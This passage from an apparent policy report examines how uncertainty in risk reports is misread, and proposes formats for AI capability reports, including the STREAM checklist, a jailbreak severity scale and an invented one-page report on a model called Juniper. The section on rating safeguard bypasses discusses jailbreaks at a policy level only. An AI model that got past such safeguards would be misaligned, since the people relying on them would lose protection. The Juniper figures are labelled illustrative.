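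Readers should rely less on a figure that could be 10% or 34%, so a small loss of trust in it is not a failure of communication. The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues found something more worrying. They halved the range around the unemployment figure for some readers and doubled it for others, but readers rated the number as about equally uncertain either way. Without anything to compare it with, they apparently could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. A report can therefore print a confidence interval without losing its readers' trust, but they may need help to see what the interval means for the decision.

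### The drug facts box

In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, physicians at Dartmouth, published two randomised trials of the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives the chance of each benefit and harm with a drug and without it. They recruited American adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers. Every participant saw advertisements for two real drugs. For half the participants, a drug facts box replaced the page of small print that normally accompanies such advertisements.

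In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs, one of them much more effective than the other. Of those who saw the box, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of those who saw the small print. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the people who saw the box chose the better one, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print. The second trial, with 219 people, covered two drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes. With the box, 72% of people could correctly state the benefit of one of the drugs, a statin, compared with 9% without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more.

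The effects are very large, partly because the small print was such a poor alternative. The trials covered only four drugs, and they do not show that a box would work better than a well-written page of text or help someone who already has the FDA's full reviews.

In a later trial with 2,944 adults, Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether a short explanation could help people deal with proxy measures. Participants chose between a drug shown only to lower cholesterol and one shown to reduce heart attacks. 59% chose the second drug without an explanation, and 71% did with a note on the difference between the two kinds of evidence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) suggests that showing what nobody has measured, for example with empty cells in a standard table, could make a source more credible.

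### A probability or a bare warning

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, compared probability forecasts with simpler ones. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, participants, mainly students, decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Some participants saw only a forecast of the overnight low, some saw that forecast with advice on whether to salt, and some saw the probability of freezing.

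In the 2012 experiments, people made better decisions when they were given the probability, which also helped them keep trusting the forecast after it had turned out wrong. In 2015 LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. Participants followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

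Good warnings can look bad. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. On a night with a 30% chance, leaving the roads untreated costs $1,800 on average, so the advice to salt is right. But the roads will not freeze on seven out of ten such nights. Someone who hears only "salt the roads" will count seven false alarms and may start ignoring the advice. A forecaster who gives the 30% chance tells them to expect those nights.

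Safeguards on AI models raise the same difficulty. If a company applies them whenever it cannot rule out a danger, many of the models that get them will turn out to have been harmless. A reader who knows only that the company applied safeguards may later conclude that it raised a false alarm.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a coloured grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, shows how urgently someone should deal with the risk. Risk matrices are related to the scoring tables used to judge significance in environmental assessment.

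In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that risk matrices, which are grids that rate risks by probability and loss, can rank risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix might have four cells, divided at a probability of 50% and a loss of $50 million. A risk that is low on both scales is green, one that is high on both is red, and the rest are yellow.

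| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Average loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | Green |
| B | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Yellow |

The grid ranks B above A, although A costs two and a half times as much on average. A lies just below both dividing lines, so it gets the same rating as a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Extra rows and columns make such errors smaller but cannot eliminate them. Cox found that the problem is worst when severe risks are also rare, as they often are. In that case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

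People who use matrices reply that matrices are meant for sorting a long list of risks and getting colleagues to discuss them, and that nobody should treat the colour as final. They also argue that the probabilities are often guesses, so an average loss of "$6.5 million" would look more exact than it is. A company that could not survive a $65 million loss might also be right to put B first.

These are fair points, but the first depends on someone looking again at the green risks. In practice, people usually stop looking at a risk once it is rated green, so A would be dropped. An assessor can also give a rough guess without a grid, by writing "somewhere between 5% and 20%" and letting the reader judge how much that matters. If a company cares more about very large losses, it can say so and give them extra weight. The grid instead gives B priority because of where its lines happen to fall.

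Cox's result is about the arithmetic of matrices. Holly Sutherland and colleagues tested how people read them in two online experiments with 2,699 people, published in 2022. A matrix was not always better than plain text. Readers understood a matrix better when its labels made clear that each step up the scale multiplied the risk instead of adding a fixed amount.

### Readers of AI test results

The experiments on officials used examples from schools, housing and other public programmes, so applying their results to AI reports is an extrapolation. Recent work on AI evaluation has looked mainly at what the reports contain. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary.

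That omission can hide most of what a decision maker needs. A common American test for unfair hiring is whether any group is selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a tool's ratio averages 85%, which on its own looks like a pass. If the ratio varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will fall below 80% about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will do so about 31% of the time.

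Wilson and colleagues propose a standard "AI Risk Report Card" to fix this, but they leave testing whether it helps anyone to future research. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that a manager can rarely tell from a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" what it is 11% of, for whom or under what conditions. This plausibly explains why such scores are hard to use. Researchers could test it the way the drug facts box was tested, by giving some managers only the score and others the missing details as well.

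### How far the results apply to real decision makers

Officials took part in the experiments on study results, effect sizes and the quality of evidence, and most of them were middle managers, programme staff or specialists. The experiments on probability words, trust, drug facts boxes, frost forecasts and matrices used students or members of the public. No minister, FDA office director or AI company executive is known to have taken part in any of these experiments.

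Two of the studies compared officials with other people. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between officials, researchers and online workers, although with only about 80 officials they could have missed a moderate one. Toma and Bell also tested 500 members of the public, whose valuations had an elasticity of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the officials. The same aids helped both groups. Experience therefore seems to reduce these errors somewhat but not remove them, so a format that confuses the public will probably confuse some officials too.

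The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to real decisions. Participants worked alone, usually for less than an hour, on invented cases where mistakes had no consequences for them. An FDA director has months, a staff of statisticians and the chance to ask questions, all of which should help. But the director also faces pressure from companies and patients, which the experiments left out and which could make misreading worse.

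The results on probability words probably apply most widely, because officials learned the meaning of "unlikely" the same way everyone else did. The results on trust are harder to apply to AI. Readers in those experiments judged figures from an official report or a health statistic, and the people who wrote them had no obvious stake in the answer. An official who reads a system card knows the company wants to release the model, and may see a wide range as either honesty or an excuse.

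## How AI capability reports could be written to reduce misreading

The company that wants to release a model usually also writes the report on how dangerous the model is. A better format would not change that, but it could make the company include information that only its testers would otherwise know, such as how close a result came to the threshold and who disagreed with the verdict. Researchers and companies have proposed several formats since 2025, and California now requires some reporting.

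### A standard for reporting biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, the results, the baseline and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so a report on a test with human graders and a human baseline can earn at most 23 points.

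A report earns points for disclosure rather than safety. It can score well even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The most useful criterion for a decision maker is about what a score would prove. Besides a score low enough to rule out a dangerous ability, a test may have a rule-in score, high enough to be strong evidence that the model has the ability. To earn the full point, a report must state any such scores, justify them, and disclose whether the testers chose them before or after running the test. In one invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, the testers register in advance that a score below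 60% would rule out expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to further testing.

Testers should set the threshold before they see the result, because more than one threshold is usually defensible. Suppose novices average 60%, experts average 70% and a model scores 64%. If testers chose the novice average in advance, they cannot rule out the danger. If they choose afterwards, they can settle on the expert average without any dishonesty, since the model does score worse than experts. Under STREAM, testers may still change their interpretation after seeing the result, but they should say that they did.

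A rule fixed early can still be a bad rule. In another of the paper's examples, a company tells the British and American government testers beforehand that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if it meets three of five conditions. One is a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and another is that specialists get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. A model with a 60-point gain and a 90% bypass rate would stay in the lower tier if it met none of the other three. An outsider who sees the rule in advance can at least object to it before the release.

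The choice of score can also decide whether a model is cleared. An invented model in the paper averages 47.3% under standard conditions, with a best run of 68.8%. With additional software tools, a larger computing allowance and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. If the rule-out score were 60%, the 47.3% average would clear the model, but the other two figures would not. STREAM says that reports should justify their choice of summary figures, usually the average and the maximum, and include results under different conditions. The higher figures matter because an attacker can try more than once and may have better tools than the testers.

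The criteria on interpretation cover matters that a company could easily leave out, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, how soon a later model might cross the threshold, and whether anyone disagreed. A report loses one point for omitting a disagreement, the same as for omitting a sample question. Two reports with equal totals can therefore have very different gaps, so a decision maker should check which points are missing.

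Good reporting helps less when the threshold is vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability but recommends replacing the company's qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### How existing test reports measure up

STREAM applies to one report at a time. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected almost 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests, and built a website that adds four kinds of information to them:

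- whether the published settings are complete enough for someone to repeat the test;
- how much documentation the test has;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks come with the test;
- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Researchers and policy staff can view the same record in different ways, but both can trace a headline score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500.

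Existing reports document tests poorly, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6%. The median test had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. For 98.2% of model and test combinations, only one party reported a score. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the allowed 5% in about half the cases.

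These figures describe the published record, not the quality of the tests. A carefully run test can be poorly documented, and an automated system that gathers documents will miss some. The collection also includes tests of ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding, so tests for weapons knowledge may be better or worse. The last finding is the most worrying for a decision maker, because second measurements are rare and often disagree with the first.

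### A severity scale for safeguard bypasses

On 30 June 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic outlined the severity scale it was drafting with other companies, and it published a fuller draft within days. In that draft, Anthropic scores a bypass, or "jailbreak", on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
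- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce an attack from common tutorials would rate CJS-0.

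The first question includes the baseline in the score. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The scale would have shown both sides which comparison to make, though it would not have settled their argument over Fable 5. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, so the capability gain was presumably zero. The administration held that the bypass unlocked the full abilities of a much stronger model, which would have put it near the top of the scale.

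A moving baseline can also hide a slow rise in danger. Suppose each of ten successive models is 5 points better at some attack than the last, and assessors ignore gains of less than 10 points. They would ignore every gain, even though the gains add up to 50 points. McCaslin and colleagues warn of the same problem in reports that compare a model only with other models. A report should therefore use a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in a stated year, alongside the current one.

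### What a single total hides

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four questions carries up to 4 points. Two very different bypasses could then have the same total.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Bypass B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Bypasses A and B both have a total score of 6, but a reader who saw only the totals would not know which one to worry about. Bypass A gives experts an ability they could not get elsewhere, but finding the bypass takes months of specialist work. Bypass B gives attackers little, and many people could find it. Officials should keep A secret while the developer fixes it, but secrecy would do little for B. If someone posts A online, its discoverability score jumps overnight from 0 to 4, which raises its total to 10. The total for B could rise by only 2.

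Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point on any question multiplies the danger by about the same factor, because adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the factors. The special rule for zero gain fits this logic, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing is harmless however easy it is to find. But nobody has shown that a point of breadth increases the danger by the same factor as a point of discoverability, so reports should show the four scores beside the total.

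The scale for rating AI jailbreaks is still changing. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems: EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and SSVC, which recommends an action instead of giving a score. Security teams evidently needed more than a severity score to decide what to fix first.

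Someone also has to assign the scores. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who report bypasses say developers listen but dispute how severe the bypasses are. A shared scale narrows these disputes but doesn't end them, because a developer can still argue for a 1 where the researcher sees a 3.

Single totals are spreading to other safety results, where they can hide large differences between models. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index to help users and decision makers choose a model. It combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For example, in a simple average, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 61% of harmless ones would score 80%, the same as a model that manages 80% on each, even though the second model fails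 to refuse twenty times as many harmful requests.

### Checking whether the decision maker understands

A complete report does not help if the decision-maker does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that companies now work too fast for careful scrutiny, and that AI can produce a coherent safety argument that nobody at the company really understands.

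One proposed remedy is a short document in which the decision maker argues, with evidence, that they understand the case well enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and where it will run, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the decision maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in plain words, predict how the conclusion would change if a fact changed, challenge the reasoning, and revise it. Possible tests include defending the argument without AI help and finding the mistake in a plausible but faulty argument that an AI system wrote.

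Nobody can master every technical detail, so decision makers may rely on specialists if they say where they are doing so and why the trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. An executive who can't calculate a confidence interval may still decide well, but not knowing that the model was tested without software tools could lead to a bad decision if real users will have those tools.

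The prediction test seems particularly promising because it is quick. On the night before the Challenger launch, someone could have asked the managers what their chart of damaged flights would look like with the undamaged flights added. A manager who could not answer would have had a reason to look at the data from all the flights.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot company's decision about whether to let an AI system write its code, and on a book's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They designed tests for decision makers but have not yet given the tests to any, so there is no evidence that the tests detect misunderstanding or lead to better decisions. A company would also need someone with enough authority to tell its chief executive that his or her answer was wrong. A decision maker who understands the evidence can still give in to pressure,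 as Thiokol's managers may have done.

### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

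The law does not specify how to write the summary or require it to include an interval, a margin or an account of dissent, so a developer could probably comply with a few sentences. A California Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach". According to another Assembly analysis, committee amendments to an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they did about it. Readers would then have known whether a model had exceeded the threshold, but not how close to it the model was.

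SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out annual third-party audits. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

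California's SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and then checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step and explains how to carry it out. It recommends that California strengthen the system of outside evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies the level of detail in safety frameworks as a choice that will shape the law's effect for years.

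The report's emphasis on outside evaluation fits the evidence, because California has so far done more to address trust than verification. The report discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### A one-page report on an invented model

In the example page below, the company, the model (Juniper) and all the numbers are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

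| | **Juniper: biological risk** |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Should Juniper go on general release on 2 March with ordinary or stronger safeguards? The chief executive decides by 23 February. If there is no decision by then, the stronger safeguards apply. |
| **Recommendation** | Release with the stronger safeguards. |
| **Threshold** | Substantial help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. On 12 January, before testing, the team set two rule-out lines: a score below 60% on a laboratory quiz, and a gain of less than 15 points in novices' written plans. |
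| **Quiz, 200 questions** | Juniper 54% (47 to 61). Novices 60%, experts 72%, best freely downloadable model 49%. |
| **Plans, 60 novices** | 43% with Juniper and 31% with the internet alone, a gain of 12 points (2 to 22). |
| **Margin** | 6 points on the quiz and 3 on the plans. Both intervals cross their lines, so the tests do not rule out the danger. |
| **Conflicting result** | With software tools and the best of five attempts, Juniper scores 66% on the quiz (59 to 73), which is over the line. |
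| **Safeguards** | Specialists got past the ordinary set in 21 of 60 attempts and the stronger set in none of 60. The true rate for the stronger set could still be 5%. |
| **Not tested** | Real laboratory work, languages other than English, and versions that users have retrained. |
| **Dissent** | Two of seven reviewers would delay general release because attackers will have tools. One would accept ordinary safeguards because a downloadable model is nearly as good. |
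| **Chance that Juniper is over the threshold** | Reviewers' estimates run from 10% to 30%. |
| **Cost of each error** | Ordinary safeguards on a dangerous model: attackers get help that nobody can take back. Stronger safeguards on a harmless one: $4 million a year, and about 2% of legitimate biology questions blocked. |
| **Other options** | A six-week release to vetted laboratories, or a four-week delay for a larger trial. |
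| **What would change the answer** | Ordinary safeguards would do if both intervals lay wholly below their lines, even with tools. A gain above 30 points, or a reliable way past the stronger safeguards, would mean no general release. |

Here is the one-line version of the same results:

> Juniper scored below the biological threshold on both preset tests.

The sentence is accurate, since 54% is below 60% and 12 points is below 15. An executive who read nothing else would probably choose the ordinary safeguards. A much weaker model that scored 20% on the quiz and gave novices no help would get the same sentence.

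The full page also lets a reader check the recommendation. If there is a 10% chance that Juniper is over the threshold, the odds are nine to one that the stronger safeguards are unnecessary. They are still the better choice for anyone who thinks the harm would be more than nine times as bad as spending $4 million a year and frustrating some biologists. At 30%, the harm only has to be about 2.3 times as bad. Almost anyone would judge a biological attack to be more than nine times as bad, so the reviewers do not need to agree on the probability. This assumes that the stronger safeguards work, which is why the page also gives the result for them.

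Readers can also tell from the page that a four-week delay is unlikely to change the decision. A trial with four times as many novices would halve the width of the interval, but if the gain stayed at 12 points, the interval would run from 7 to 17 and still include 15. The team would need about 670 people to bring the top of the interval down to the 15-point line, and even then the quiz result with tools would be on the wrong side of its own line.

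### Why each line is there

The page starts with the exact decision because a badly framed question can make the answers misleading. The FDA asked its advisers to judge one aducanumab trial without considering the other, and some advisers voted no because they objected to the question. The page also dates the threshold, to guard against someone replacing it with a looser one after it has been exceeded, as assessors in British Columbia sometimes did with limits on projects.

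The scores appear in percentage points because local officials were more likely to recommend a programme when they read its effect as a percentage change. Juniper's 12-point gain could also be called a 39% improvement. The baselines serve the same purpose as the column in a drug facts box that shows results without the drug. They provide the comparison that officials lacked when they put export controls on Fable 5.

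The margin line states what the intervals mean for the decision because, in the experiments on unemployment figures, readers shown a range could not tell whether it was wide or narrow. A pass needs a margin too, because passing results can differ widely. In the 2026 bank stress tests, First Citizens and Charles Schwab both stayed above the minimum, but their lowest capital ratios were 6.7% and 32.2%.

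A capability report could put any conflicting result on its own line so that nobody averages it away or leaves it out. Biogen stopped two trials after a pooled analysis combined good results from one with bad results from the other. The report could also list what nobody tested, which would have been the most valuable line in several cases. Dexia passed a test that did not cover its ability to borrow, and the Challenger launch criteria did not include the temperature of the joints.

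A capability report could include the reasons for any dissent, since readers can't infer them from a vote count. From the FDA's 8–5 vote on selinexor, readers could not tell whether the eight doubted the drug or only wanted to wait for more data. By the day of the Challenger launch, senior NASA officials had either heard nothing of the engineers' objections or heard only that someone had raised a concern and it was settled. The report could also give the probability as a number, because half the readers in the climate experiment took "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 33% or more.

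Stating the costs shows when a disagreement is about values rather than science, as the one over liraglutide partly was. Listing the other options helps because a narrow no can often become a limited yes, as the FDA does with drug labels. The last line gives outsiders something to check later. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, it reserved the right to bring them back but did not name a test result that would make it do so.

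### Length, secrecy, framing and delay

A one-page summary with a fixed layout would put a report's main limitations in front of executives who will never read far enough to find them, although a busy executive may not read even one page. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report runs to 186 pages. Its summary of findings takes up about four of them, and the limitations of its main argument about misaligned models begin on page 67. Specialists could still read the full report.

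The harder problem is that people can read a line and still give it no weight. The officials who read Spohn and colleagues' tables of up to 15 rows gave little weight to the quality of the evidence. The Juniper page has 14 rows, and its readers could do the same. Stating the consequence of a number, as the margin line does, may help by doing the arithmetic for the reader, as Toma and Bell's calculator did.

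Researchers could test how a report's length affects decisions by randomly giving officials and executives the one-line version, the one-page version or the full report for several invented models whose true danger the researchers know. They would then compare how often each group made the right decision and how long it took. They could easily add Barrett and colleagues' prediction test, for example by asking readers what they would do if the gain were 20 points instead of 12.

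When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement about them. They also show how to black out the dangerous parts of a sample question while leaving its difficulty clear. Most of the Juniper page would be safe to publish, because a margin or a dissenting opinion would not help anyone grow a virus. The list of untested areas is riskier, since attackers could learn from it where to look. The decision maker should still see everything, but the public version could state that three gaps exist and that government testers have the details.

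The company also keeps a great deal of control over the framing, because it picks the tests, recruits the "novices" and decides which downloadable model to use for comparison. A weak baseline group would make Juniper look more dangerous, and a strong comparison model would make its release look harmless. No template would have stopped Volkswagen from manipulating its emissions tests or Merck from obscuring data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx, two cases that McCaslin and colleagues cite.

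A standard page still makes manipulation harder, because a blank line is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long report. It would also help if dissenters wrote their own entry, so that whoever wrote the recommendation could not soften it, and if an outside tester repeated at least one of the main results. Outside testing would cost more, but the record compiled by Reuel and colleagues shows how rarely anyone does it now.

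Finally, a page full of intervals and gaps gives a reluctant decision maker many reasons to wait. When Vivalt and Coville showed participants wide intervals, the participants moved money from cash payments to further research. That can be the right response, but a company or a lobbyist can use it to put off an unwelcome decision. Uncertainty can also encourage action, as when Thiokol's managers took inconclusive data as permission to launch.

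The report should still disclose the uncertainty, but it can also state what would be lost by waiting, whether more evidence could change the choice, and what happens if nobody decides. On the Juniper page, the stronger safeguards apply by default if the chief executive is still asking for more data after 23 February.
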